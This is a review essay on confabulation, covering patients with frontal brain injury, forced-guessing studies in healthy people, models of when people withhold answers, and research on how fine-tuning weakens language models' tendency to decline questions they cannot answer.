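*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) sets out a framework for how people judge where their memories came from. As *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017) explains, the framework holds that people infer a memory's source from its contents, because the memory has no label naming its source. These contents are sights and sounds, details of place and time, meaning and emotion, and traces of imagining or reasoning. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that it was on the radio.

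The framework grew out of earlier research by Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye on reality monitoring, which is how people judge whether a memory came from perception or from their own mind. In their model, which Schooler (1986) summarises in *qualities of the unreal*, memories of perceived events include, on average, more detail about sensations, place and time than memories of imagined events, which include more information about the thinking that produced them. The memory of a vivid fantasy can therefore resemble the memory of a faint perception.

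Suppose a volunteer hears a woman say "apple" and then imagines her saying "river". Later the volunteer must decide which words the woman spoke. The memory of "river" includes her pitch and accent, which are normally good evidence that a word was heard. If imagining the word took little effort, the memory contains little evidence that it was imagined, so the volunteer says the woman spoke both words. Garrison and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made this mistake more often when they had imagined words in the speaker's voice than in their own.

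The misleading evidence can also come from a different memory. In *Reality monitoring of physically similar and conceptually related objects*, Henkel and Franklin found that people were more likely to claim they had seen an imagined object if it resembled something they had seen. The more such objects it resembled, the more errors they made.

Garrison and colleagues tested 45 people with familiar pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The volunteers received either both words or only the first, in which case they supplied the second themselves. They then judged whether they had perceived or imagined the second word. They were less accurate when they had heard the pairs than when they had read them, and when they had repeated the pairs silently than when they had said them aloud. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse. Forgetting does not explain this, because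 they recognised pairs they had completed themselves better than pairs they had received whole (89.8% against 82.8%, after a correction for false alarms).

People can catch some of these errors by reasoning more slowly. A train ticket in a coat pocket supports the memory of a journey, and a friend who was there can cast doubt on it. But many patients who confabulate hold to their accounts against much stronger evidence.

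### What patients say and do

Schnider, von Däniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, describe a 58-year-old woman whose memory failed after an artery burst at the base of her frontal lobes. She did not believe she was in a hospital. She thought she had several rooms in the building, explained how she had arranged them, and walked into another patient's room saying it was her living room. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse because she believed her little boy had not been fed yet. All her children were adults, and being told this regularly upset her.

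When the researchers tested her memory for a list of words, she invented nothing. She was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list.

Clinicians distinguish provoked confabulations, which answer a question, from spontaneous ones, which are unprompted. An examiner can never be sure that a remark was unprompted, so Schnider and colleagues called patients spontaneous confabulators only if they had acted on their false beliefs. Six of the 16 amnesic patients met this criterion. The researchers measured provoked confabulation by counting intrusions, which are words a patient produces when recalling a list that were not on it. Two of the six spontaneous confabulators produced a normal number of intrusions, while several patients who produced many never acted on a false belief.

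The word "provoked" can mislead here, because other researchers use it for false answers to questions about a patient's life. In *Forms of confabulation*, Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues (2012) therefore use four terms: intrusions, momentary confabulations (false statements, usually in reply to a question), behaviourally spontaneous confabulations (which patients act on while disoriented), and fantastic confabulations (which make no sense in the real world). One of their patients said that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy.

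Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, report that bizarre confabulations made up less than 5% of the total in earlier studies. Most confabulations are plausible and draw on habits. When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman how her illness had begun, she said that she had a sore throat and could not go to school, and that her mother called the doctor. Her answer was recognizably false only because of her age.

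Patients who act on their confabulations are usually sure of them. In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who repeatedly left therapy sessions at the clinic where she was a patient, convinced that she worked there and had people to see. Common causes of this kind of confabulation are a burst aneurysm of the anterior communicating artery, head injury and encephalitis. Schnider reports that whenever the damage was confined to one area, it affected the rear of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eye sockets, or regions directly connected to it. Dalla Barba and La Corte count more than 20 damaged regions, but their count covers every kind of confabulation.

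### Failures of checking and filtering

One family of theories, developed by Burgess and Shallice and by Moscovitch and Gilboa, treats remembering as a search followed by a check. A cue brings up a memory, and the person tests it against the purpose of the search and whatever else they know. Confabulation results when a faulty memory passes this test. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) describes two possible failures in Moscovitch and Gilboa's version. An early, unconscious process may give a wrong memory a strong feeling of rightness, or a later, deliberate process may fail to detect that it is wrong.

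In the studies Nahum and colleagues review, confabulating patients gave more false details than other patients about personal experiences and historical events. They also made more errors when they retold fairy tales and Bible stories. A fairy tale has no date in the patient's own life, so confusion about personal time can't be the whole explanation. However, in one comparison a confabulating patient did no worse than other patients at judging the source of memories. Tests of planning and mental flexibility also did not distinguish patients who acted on their confabulations from others with equally severe amnesia. If a check has failed in these patients, it is too specific for either kind of test to detect.

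Schnider's theory is that they have lost a filter that suppresses memories with no bearing on the present. The 1996 study tested this with 120 pictures, some of which recurred, and patients had to say when they had already seen one. An hour later they took a second run with the same pictures, in which different ones recurred. They had to disregard the first run and report only repeats within the second. The researchers measured the patients' confusion between the runs as

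$$\frac{FP_2}{H_2} - \frac{FP_1}{H_1}$$

where $H$ is the number of repeats a patient correctly recognised in a run and $FP$ the number of pictures wrongly called repeats. A patient with 30 correct recognitions in each run, but 6 false alarms in the first and 21 in the second, would score 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

All five spontaneous confabulators who took the test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy volunteer. Some had performed normally on the first run, so they could store new memories. They lacked a sense of whether a familiar picture belonged to the current run.

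Nahum and colleagues found the same difference in a larger group, with an average of 0.52 for patients who acted on their confabulations and 0.18 for other amnesic patients. They also asked patients to predict which of two faces would have a black disk on its nose. When the disk moved to the other face, the patients who acted on their confabulations still chose the original face 74% of the time, compared with 24% for the others. The psychiatrist behaved similarly when she went on expecting patients who were never there.

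Schnider places the filter very early. In healthy people, brain activity distinguishes memories that don't belong to the current run within 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises the picture. That would explain the patients' confidence, because nothing has marked the memory as doubtful by the time they become aware of it. His theory has the best experimental support of any, but mainly for patients who act on their confabulations. It does not explain intrusions, which were unrelated to either test.

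### Time and motive

Dalla Barba attributes confabulation to a disturbance of temporal consciousness, the awareness of having a personal past, present and future. His patients typically mistake a habit for a particular event, past or future. For example, they say they will go to work tomorrow when they no longer have a job. They can still answer questions about public history and about likely medical breakthroughs in the next ten years, so they have not lost the general concept of time.

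Dalla Barba and La Corte argue that this awareness depends on the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories. When the hippocampus is destroyed on both sides of the brain, they say, patients lose the awareness entirely and do not confabulate. When it survives at least partly but is damaged or receives distorted information, the awareness remains but goes wrong. They cite a review of 79 confabulating patients, none of whom had hippocampal damage. Schnider disagrees, reporting that patients can confabulate even with extensive hippocampal damage. Nahum and colleagues add that supporters of theories based on a disturbed sense of time have proposed no specific experiments to test them. Dalla Barba's account is more useful for describing what patients confabulate about than for explaining why they do it.

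Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues looked at the content of confabulations and found that it tended to be more pleasant than the truth. They proposed that patients' wishes influence which memories come to mind. Not all confabulations fit this explanation. One man in Nahum and colleagues' study believed he had to arrange the funeral of his wife and daughter, who both visited him regularly.

Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, gave 19 healthy people a version of Schnider's picture test with pleasant and neutral images. The brain signal associated with filtering was the same for both, which suggests that pleasantness does not weaken the filter in healthy people. Wishes could still affect which memories come to mind once the filter has failed, so the two theories could both be right about different steps.

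### The evidence against gap-filling

In 1901 the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer described confabulations that seemed to spare patients the embarrassment of a failed memory. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still defined confabulation as the recitation of imaginary events "to fill gaps in memory".

Schnider and colleagues tested it by asking 15 questions about things that do not exist, such as who Princess Lolita is, where Premont is and what a water-cove is. Nobody can know the answers, so everyone has a gap to fill. The researchers mixed these with 15 questions about real people, places and words, and told patients only to answer as well as they could.

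| Group | People tested | Fake questions answered, mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 12 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Spontaneous confabulators | 5 | 3.2 | 1 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0 |

The groups did not differ significantly. Two of the five spontaneous confabulators answered no fake questions, and neither did seven of the ten other patients. The number answered was also unrelated to the number of intrusions. In an earlier study by Mercer and colleagues (1977), examiners pressed patients harder. They returned to questions that patients had been unable to answer and pretended that the patients had answered them the first time. Patients' willingness to answer was again unrelated to how much they confabulated.

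The 1996 test could have missed a real difference because it included only five spontaneous confabulators. The published figures imply that one of them answered seven of the fake questions and another answered eight, which accounts for nearly all of the group's high average. So some patients fill gaps, but a person can confabulate severely without filling gaps.

Questions about fake places and princesses may also be the wrong ones to test, since patients mostly confabulate about their own lives. Dalla Barba's questionnaire includes personal questions that hardly anyone could answer. Triviño and colleagues give an example from the Spanish version, "What did you do on March 13, 1985?" Another question is who won the World Cup in 1977, a year without one. In Nahum and colleagues' study, all 19 patients who took the questionnaire confabulated at least once, averaging 6.8 confabulations each.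 But they confabulated so rarely on the unanswerable questions that the researchers did not analyse those answers separately. Of the 25 patients in the same study who took the fake-question test, 20 answered none of the fake questions.

*Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* describes an exception, a man, C, who gave an unusual number of confabulated answers to personal questions of this kind, as an earlier patient had.

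Gap-filling remains a possible explanation for some momentary confabulations. Nahum and colleagues found that patients who answered more fake questions also gave more confabulated answers on Dalla Barba's questionnaire, with a correlation of 0.69. But much of that correlation depends on the man with the helicopter story, who scored highest on both. Calculated from the individual scores of the other 14 patients, it is only about 0.3.

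Single cases support it better. One woman in the 1996 study, when asked where she was, made up a story to explain why the hospital had to be in a different city. She invented plans for the day only when someone asked about them, never acted on them, and gave no clear sign of believing them. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, who had been married for 30 years but said it was four months. When someone asked how he had four children, he replied that they were adopted. The first answer may be a failure of memory, but the second looks like an attempt to reconcile the first with having four children.

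Patients recalling a word list may produce intrusions simply because they search a damaged memory more widely. Schnider and colleagues suggested this in 1996, after finding that patients who produced more intrusions also recalled more of the correct words. Nahum and colleagues could not confirm it, because none of their measures predicted how many intrusions a patient produced.

### A treatment that corrects every error

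Correction might help confabulating patients recall the truth if their memories of it are not simply lost. Triviño and colleagues enrolled 20 patients who had been confabulating for at least three months after a brain injury. Ten received nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited. In each session, a patient studied 12 items, such as pictures, news stories and family photographs, and tried to recall them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then reviewed every answer and corrected each error by showing the item again. She also told patients to think before answering and explained that giving no answer was better than guessing.

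Before and after the three weeks, all the patients took similar tests without feedback, with 72 chances to recall an item. The table shows the average number of responses of each kind.

| Group | Confabulations | Correct answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated | 30.0 → 8.1 | 22.0 → 42.6 | 26.3 → 22.3 |
| Waiting | 29.9 → 35.5 | 20.9 → 22.0 | 29.5 → 19.2 |

Five patients from the waiting group later had the treatment, and their confabulations fell to an average of 11.0. Relatives reported fewer arguments and less need for supervision at home. The evidence that the benefit lasts is limited, because the researchers followed up only five treated patients, one of them at 18 months.

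The last column shows that even before treatment, patients left more than a third of the items unanswered, which is hard to reconcile with a compulsion to fill every gap. The therapist encouraged the treated patients to stay silent when unsure, but afterwards they gave more correct answers rather than staying silent more often. Triviño and colleagues conclude that the main fault lies early in retrieval and that later checking is largely preserved. But patients may also have learned to study the items more carefully, in which case the trial is weaker evidence about why they confabulated.

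The trial was small and not randomised. The researchers assigned patients in sequence at first and later according to where they lived, and the therapist knew who was in which group. Because the control group was a waiting list, the trial also cannot separate the effect of correction from that of nine sessions of memory practice and attention. Still, natural recovery is unlikely to explain a fall of nearly three quarters in the treated group alongside a rise in the other.

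### Confabulating the truth

In all of these studies, an answer counts as a confabulation only if it is false. Michaelian (2016), in *Confabulating, Misremembering, Relearning*, argues that this is a mistake, because the same faulty process can produce a true answer. Suppose a patient with no memory of the morning goes by his old habit and says he had coffee at breakfast. If the hospital happened to serve him coffee, he is right, but he reached the answer the same way he does when he is wrong.

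Michaelian's definition therefore depends on whether the process that produced a memory is reliable, meaning that it tends to produce accurate ones.

| Process | Accurate result | Inaccurate result |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Remembering | Misremembering |
| Unreliable | True confabulation | False confabulation |

Misremembering is an error that occurs while memory is working normally, as when healthy people study a list of related words and then recall a related word that was not on it. Michaelian adds the condition that the process must be internal to the person, to exclude someone who reads about an event in an old diary and mistakes the information for a memory.

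*A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* also accepts that a confabulation can be true, but it belongs to a rival tradition in which a real memory must be causally connected to the original experience. Michaelian rejects that requirement. He defends a simulation theory, in which remembering means constructing a past event from any available information, even if none of it comes from the event.

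This makes the coffee drinker a difficult case. If the hospital serves coffee every morning, his guess about breakfast will almost always be right, but the same reliance on habit misleads him about where he lives and whether he still has a job. Whether he remembers his breakfast or confabulates it then depends on whether one defines the process narrowly, as answering questions about breakfast, or broadly, as answering questions about his life.

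## What happens when healthy people must answer beyond their knowledge

Healthy people can also come to believe things they have made up when an interviewer refuses to accept "I don't know". Psychologists have studied such interviews since the late 1990s, partly because police sometimes press witnesses in the same way. In other experiments, a wrong guess helps people learn, provided they then see the right answer.

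### Inventing an answer under pressure

Ackil and Zaragoza ran the first of these experiments in 1998. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes how children and college students watched nine minutes of a film that included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a quarrel. An interviewer then asked them questions about the film, including some about details that never appeared in it. *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects* gives the example of asking what someone stole when nobody had stolen anything. One group had to answer every question and guess when in doubt, while the other was told to answer only when certain.

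A week later, the volunteers had to say which details they had discussed in the interview and which they had seen in the film. Those who had been forced to answer claimed to have seen some of the things they had invented, and the children did this more often than the students did.

The volunteers knew they were guessing during the interview, so their answers became confabulations only later, when the volunteers mistook them for memories. One explanation, from the source monitoring framework, is that people usually have to picture a detail to invent it, and may later mistake their memory of that picture for something they saw.

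People can also come to remember whole events they invented. Riesthuis and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Chrobak and Zaragoza showed volunteers a film of a camp counsellor losing her balance and knocking food off a table. The interviewer falsely told some volunteers that a prank had caused the fall, then made them say what the prank was, who had played it and how. Before the memory test, the researchers warned some of the volunteers that the interview had included questions nobody could answer.

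After one week, the warned volunteers who had been made to invent a prank were not significantly more likely to report one than warned volunteers who had not. After eight weeks, volunteers often described their invented pranks when asked to recall the film, whether or not they had been warned. Some of them had rejected the same story at one week. The warning probably helped only while people remembered the film well enough to check the story against it. Chrobak and Zaragoza later suggested that people absorb an invented event more easily when it explains something they really saw.

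Approval from the interviewer makes the problem worse. In a 2001 study by Zaragoza and colleagues, the interviewer responded to an invented answer by either saying it was right or giving a neutral "O.K." A week later, volunteers were more likely to remember the confirmed inventions as real and more confident about them. The effect was still present after one to two months. In a 2007 study by Hanba and Zaragoza, people whose inventions had been confirmed also repeated them more often, produced them faster and showed less doubt.

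### How strong the evidence is

Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. On average, forcing people to answer raised the number of invented details they later reported by 0.61 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person who had to answer has about a two-in-three chance of reporting more invented details than a randomly chosen person who did not.

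The results varied so much that the effect in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.84 and 2.05. Seven other studies qualified but did not provide usable data, and the researchers could not include the results of the 1998 experiment. In one of the weaker results, Otgaar and colleagues (2014) found the effect in children aged six to eight but not in children aged ten to twelve or in college students.

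The size of the effect also depends on the comparison. Studies that compared details a person had to invent with false details the same person first encountered in the final test found a large average effect of 1.12. Studies that compared different groups of people found an average of only 0.32, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

One possible reason is that the questions are misleading. Asking what someone stole implies that there was a theft, even if the listener doesn't answer. In two studies, people who had not been forced to answer still responded more often to unanswerable questions they had heard before than to new ones. So some of the effect probably comes from hearing the question rather than inventing an answer.

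However, 0.32 understates the effect of forced answering, because half of the 18 results behind it compare people who had to invent an answer with people who also invented one, but by choice. When Riesthuis and colleagues left out those comparisons, the average effect was 0.87, although that figure again includes comparisons within the same person.

In studies by Pezdek and colleagues, volunteers watched a film of a carjacking and were then asked about details it hadn't shown, for example the logo on a suspect's shirt, which was plain. Some had to answer, while others could say "I don't know". Those who chose to answer were more likely than those forced to answer to repeat the same false answer later.

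Choosing to answer may not have caused this. The researchers left out people who had said "I don't know", so the group that answered by choice contained only people willing to name a logo. Many of them may have believed they had seen one. The forced group also included people who would have said "I don't know" if allowed.

### Deciding whether to answer

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, proposed a model of how people make this choice. A person first retrieves the best available answer, then estimates the probability $P_a$ that it is correct, and gives the answer only if

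$$P_a \ge P_{rc}$$

where $P_{rc}$ is a criterion that depends on the rewards for being right and the costs of being wrong. Someone who must answer every question effectively has a criterion of zero.

The model separates two measures of memory. Quantity is the share of all questions answered correctly, and accuracy is the share of given answers that are correct. A witness who names three of the five people present, and nobody else, scores 60% on quantity and 100% on accuracy. If the witness also names someone who was not there, accuracy falls to 75% and quantity stays the same.

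This example adapts one of Koriat and Goldsmith's simulations. Suppose someone has a possible answer to each of 110 questions, with ten answers at each level of confidence from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. The person's confidence is well calibrated, so seven of the ten answers held with 70% confidence are right. The last two columns show the total score if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one loses either one point or ten.

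| Criterion | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy | Quantity | Score (−1 if wrong) | Score (−10 if wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (forced) | 55 | 55 | 50% | 50% | 0 | −495 |
| 20% | 54 | 36 | 60% | 49% | 18 | −306 |
| 50% | 45 | 15 | 75% | 41% | 30 | −105 |
| 90% | 19 | 1 | 95% | 17% | 18 | 9 |

Raising the criterion from 0% to 50% removes 40 wrong answers and 10 correct ones. Raising it from 50% to 90% removes only 14 more wrong answers but 26 more correct ones. Lowering it from 50% to 20% adds 9 correct answers and 21 wrong ones.

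All this assumes that confidence predicts whether an answer is right. If half the answers at every level of confidence were right, a criterion of 50% would leave 30 correct answers and 30 wrong ones. Accuracy would be no better than under forced answering, and quantity would fall to 27%.

Koriat and Goldsmith tested the model on 71 students with 60 general-knowledge questions. Some students had to recall the answers, and others chose from five options. All the students first answered every question and rated their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again and could skip questions. A correct answer earned one shekel, and a wrong one cost either one shekel or ten, depending on the group.

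| Test | Forced: correct | Small penalty: accuracy | Small penalty: quantity | Large penalty: accuracy | Large penalty: quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.7% | 76.4% | 38.0% | 88.1% | 38.5% |
| Multiple choice | 63.5% | 84.4% | 47.3% | 91.1% | 43.6% |

The option to skip made the students' answers far more accurate but lowered quantity somewhat. The larger penalty appeared to raise accuracy on the recall test without lowering quantity, but the students who faced it had also done better on the forced test. After Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for this difference across both kinds of test, the larger penalty raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered quantity from 44.6% to 39.1%.

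Only 1.1% of the students' answers changed between the two tests, so their accuracy rose because they withheld weak answers, not because they remembered more. Given the rewards, the best criterion was 50% with the small penalty and 91% with the large one. The students' estimated criteria averaged 61% and 84%, so they adjusted to the penalty, but by less than they should have.

People can also give a vaguer answer instead of skipping a question. Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended the model to cover how precisely people answer. A witness who isn't sure whether a car was doing 50 or 60 miles an hour can say it was going fast, which is less informative but more likely to be true.

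### When confidence misleads

In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a test that included ordinary questions and questions that tend to prompt a confident wrong answer. For example, many people say the capital of Australia is Sydney instead of Canberra. Students again earned one shekel for each correct answer and lost one for each wrong answer.

The option to skip raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0% on the ordinary questions, but only from 11.8% to 21.0% on the misleading ones, and the students lost money on those. The greater difficulty of the misleading questions does not explain the difference. When Koriat and Goldsmith put together a set of ordinary but very difficult questions, on which forced accuracy was about as low (11.2%), the option to skip raised accuracy to 63.0%.

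The students required similar levels of confidence before answering either kind of question, averaging 68% for the ordinary ones and 63% for the misleading ones. On the misleading questions, however, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right. Being allowed to say "I don't know" therefore does little to help people who cannot tell when they don't know. Koriat and Goldsmith cite evidence that patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or frontal lobe damage may have this difficulty more generally.

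### Wrong guesses followed by the right answer

Teachers often try to keep learners from making mistakes because they think people learn their own errors. In *Unsuccessful retrieval attempts enhance subsequent learning*, Kornell, Hays and Bjork (2009) tested this view by asking people questions they could not answer. Some questions were about invented history, such as "What peace treaty ended the Calumet War?" In other experiments, people saw a word such as "whale" and guessed which loosely related word the researchers had chosen, such as "mammal". The researchers excluded the few correct guesses.

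People later remembered answers better when they had first guessed wrong than when they had seen the question and answer together. In *The pretesting effect*, Richland, Kornell and Kao (2009) found a similar benefit with an essay about vision. People who tried and failed to answer questions before reading the essay did better on those questions afterwards than people who had spent the extra time reading.

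In *When and Why a Failed Test Potentiates the Effectiveness of Subsequent Study* (Hays, Kornell and Bjork, 2012), a failed guess helped people learn word pairs when the correct answer followed immediately, but the benefit mostly disappeared when the answer came later. One explanation, which Grimaldi and Karpicke (2012) explored, is that searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, which make the correct answer easier to store. This fits related pairs like "whale" and "mammal" better than questions about the fictional Calumet War, because the name of an imaginary treaty isn't in anyone's memory.

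These results do not contradict the interview studies. The learning experiments tested whether people remembered the right answer, while the interview studies tested whether people believed they had seen what they had invented. The interview questions also had no right answer that people could be told afterwards.

The learners also produced false answers but suffered no lasting harm, so producing one is not enough to cause it. Correction more likely explains the difference. The learners found out at once that they were wrong, whereas nobody corrected the witnesses at the time, and some were told they were right. Triviño and colleagues' treatment for confabulating patients, which corrected every error, also fits this explanation. But the feedback studies compared approval with a neutral response, not with correction, so they do not show how much immediate correction would have helped.

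### Whether forced guessing becomes a habit

Most of these experiments followed what happened to a particular invented answer. They did not test whether making people guess left them more willing to guess at other questions, which is the human equivalent of the habit that Schulman and Goldberg feared in models.

The closest evidence, from Koriat and Goldsmith's second experiment, suggests that being forced to answer makes people more cautious about guessing later, rather than less. Some students had to answer every question before they took the version that allowed skipping, and others took the two versions in the opposite order. When they could skip, the students who had already been forced to guess required more confidence before answering, 75% on average against 56%. Most of the difference came from the misleading questions (79% against 47%). On the ordinary ones, the thresholds were 71%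 and 65%, too close to count as a real difference in so small a group.

Koriat and Goldsmith also noticed that students in their first experiment, who all had to answer before they were allowed to skip, then chose to answer only 50% of the recall questions. In an earlier study with the same questions and rewards, students who could skip from the start answered 63%.

So a single round of forced guessing seems to make people slightly more cautious, if it has any effect. However, the students saw the same questions both times and knew that mistakes would now cost them money. They had also rated their confidence in every forced answer, which may have made them notice how often they were guessing. Guessing for a long time without penalty, or with praise, could have a different effect.

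## Whether fine-tuning removes knowledge or the habit of withholding an answer

Koriat and Goldsmith's students did not become more willing to answer after being forced to guess, but a language model studied by Becker and colleagues did after comparable training. When its training answers contained claims beyond its knowledge, it almost stopped refusing to write biographies, even though every version of the training data had the same number of refusals. This failure differs from losing a fact, such as who composed *Norma*, and the rival explanations differ most in how they account for it.

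### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each explanation predicts when developers fine-tune a model on facts it does not know.

| Outcome | Imitation teaches the model to answer regardless | New facts damage old ones | Main causes lie outside SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on known facts | Little change, unless the habit spreads to familiar questions | Falls, most where new and old facts overlap | Little change |
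| Specific answers to never-known questions | More | No increase | About as many as before |
| Abstention | Falls, even with refusals in the training data | Steady, or rises as old facts become unfamiliar | Depends on what later training rewards |
| Internal signal of not knowing | Survives, but affects the answer less | May blur as representations shift | Present since pre-training |

Fine-tuning could cause a model both to lose known facts and to guess more readily. Kaplan and colleagues found evidence against a learned habit of guessing, but that evidence comes only from known facts, so a model could still learn to guess on unfamiliar questions.

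Measuring how often a model declines to answer is the best way to tell whether fine-tuning removed knowledge or the habit of withholding an answer. If training on new facts only damaged knowledge of old ones, more questions would become unfamiliar, and a model that declines unfamiliar questions would decline more often. It should decline less often if it learns to answer unfamiliar questions too.

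### The same refusals with different answers

Becker and colleagues had already split the Open Assistant answers into claims and tested which ones Qwen3-4B-Base knew. When they removed the unknown claims, some answers had too little left to be useful, and a helper model replaced these with refusals. For this experiment they used 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and made three versions of the answers, with only known claims, only unknown claims, or equal numbers of both. Claims that require no factual knowledge, such as opinions, stayed in all three. The prompts and training settings did not change.

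They then asked each model for 500 biographies and for descriptions of the 500 subjects in WildHalu.

| Known claims in training answers | Claims per training answer | Biographies: refusals | Biographies: claims supported | WildHalu: refusals | WildHalu: claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.5 | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13.8 | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 12.6 | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

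Interference does not explain the lack of refusals. If training on the unknown claims had damaged the model's memory of people, refusals would have been appropriate more often.

A more likely reason is that the unknown claims made the refusals unpredictable. When the answers contain only known claims, the whole training set fits the rule that the model answers when it has the knowledge and declines when it doesn't. A model with some internal signal of not knowing can use that signal to predict which prompts get a refusal. When the answers also contain unknown claims, the same signal accompanies many of the 1,777 answers, so it no longer predicts a refusal. The model has to link the 302 refusals to something else, such as the topics of those prompts, which a request for a biography may not share.

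This remains an inference because Becker and colleagues did not examine the model's internal activity. It fits Kang and colleagues' finding that attaching "I don't know" to randomly chosen questions did not teach a model which questions to decline. It also fits the result of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. A model trained on the original Open Assistant answers, without the added refusals, declined to write four biographies, as many as the model trained on unknown claims and 302 refusals.

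The results for 50% and 0% probably look alike because whether a model refuses is mostly determined at the start of its answer. With more than a dozen claims per answer, a half-unknown set would contain few factual answers that the model could have given entirely from its own knowledge. Both sets therefore train it to begin answers that it lacks the knowledge to complete. Refusals also had little room to fall further, since there were already only 13 in 500. On WildHalu, where the decline was less abrupt, refusals roughly halved at each step.

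No run used training data in which between 50% and 100% of claims were known, the range where ordinary data fall. If a few unknown claims per answer are enough to stop a model from declining when it doesn't know the answer, ordinary data would have much the same effect as the half-unknown set.

The rise in supported claims is harder to interpret than the fall in refusals, because a model that declines to describe obscure people will score higher on the biographies it does write, even if it is no more accurate on any given person. In a separate comparison of individual subjects, Becker and colleagues found that a model trained on rewritten answers refused almost only where ordinary SFT had produced hallucinations. Much of the gain from 39% to 52% may therefore come from leaving out the biographies most prone to hallucination.

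The researchers did not control the number of claims per training answer. Answers with a smaller share of known claims had fewer claims overall, because unknown claims are rarer. This affected the models' WildHalu descriptions, which the published figures imply had about 16 claims each after training on known claims and 12 after training on unknown ones. The biographies hardly differed, at 18 and 19 claims. Shorter training answers would normally encourage shorter and safer replies, so they probably did not cause the extra errors, but the experiment cannot rule out an effect on refusals.

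Another possible confound is that the all-unknown set contained more false claims as well as more unfamiliar ones. Crowd workers make mistakes, and a test of what the model can recall is more likely to class a false claim as unknown. The experiment also used only one small model and one dataset.

### How fine-tuning can erase abstention

Becker and colleagues' models had to learn to refuse during SFT. Models already trained as assistants usually decline some questions, and further fine-tuning can undo this. *SEAT* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) taught Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct new facts from two sets of invented facts and one set of recent news, then asked the models questions they had no way of answering. After ordinary training of all the weights, human judges found no case in which either model appropriately admitted ignorance on any of the three sets.

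For example, Llama was asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended. Before fine-tuning, the model replied that it had no information about the announcement. After fine-tuning on unrelated invented facts, it replied, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

This looks like a learned habit of answering, but the experiment does not show that the new facts caused it. Every ordinary training example paired a question with a specific answer, so practice at answering might have been enough to create the habit. The researchers did not test this by running the same training with facts the models already knew.

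Their remedy suggests that interference plays a role. They trained only a random subset of the weights and made copies of the training questions in which an invented name replaced the subject's. A penalty kept the model's responses to these copies close to what they had been before fine-tuning. The models still learned the new facts, and judges found that they appropriately admitted ignorance on 95% to 100% of the unanswerable questions. The best existing method they tried, mixing other unfamiliar material into the training data, preserved such admissions on 49% to 81%.

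If protecting the model's response to similar names preserves abstention, then training it to answer about one person probably also makes it answer about strangers with similar names. In an associative memory, "I don't know" is the model's response to an unfamiliar key, and training on a nearby key overwrites that response. Interference may therefore damage abstention as well as facts, which makes the two explanations harder to separate.

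### Whether a signal of not knowing survives

A model can decline selectively only if something in its internal activity differs between questions it can and cannot answer. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic, gave early evidence of such a difference. The researchers had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was true. They also trained models to estimate the probability of knowing an answer before proposing one. The models did well at both, and the second estimate rose appropriately when the prompt included a relevant source, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of task.

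Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found a signal of this kind inside Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that each tend to respond to one thing. They sorted basketball players, films, cities and songs by whether the model could recall facts about them, then looked for features that were active almost only for one of the two groups. One feature responded to names such as LeBron James, and another to names such as Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Both features separated the two groups in all four categories.

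The researchers found these features in the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. When the researchers strengthened the unknown-name feature, the smaller chat model declined almost every question about unfamiliar names and also declined to answer about a famous player. When they removed that feature from the weights, refusals fell sharply. Strengthening the known-name feature led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

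Ferrando and colleagues concluded that chat fine-tuning used a signal that already existed after pre-training. If so, further fine-tuning could weaken the connection between the signal and refusal without destroying the signal.

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude, which declines to answer by default. In the circuits they traced, features for being unable to answer are active unless features for familiar names suppress them. This can fail when the name is familiar but the fact is not. In one case, Claude credited a researcher whose name was familiar with a paper that other people had written. A familiar name is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model has learned a particular fact, which matters most in long answers about people it has learned little about.

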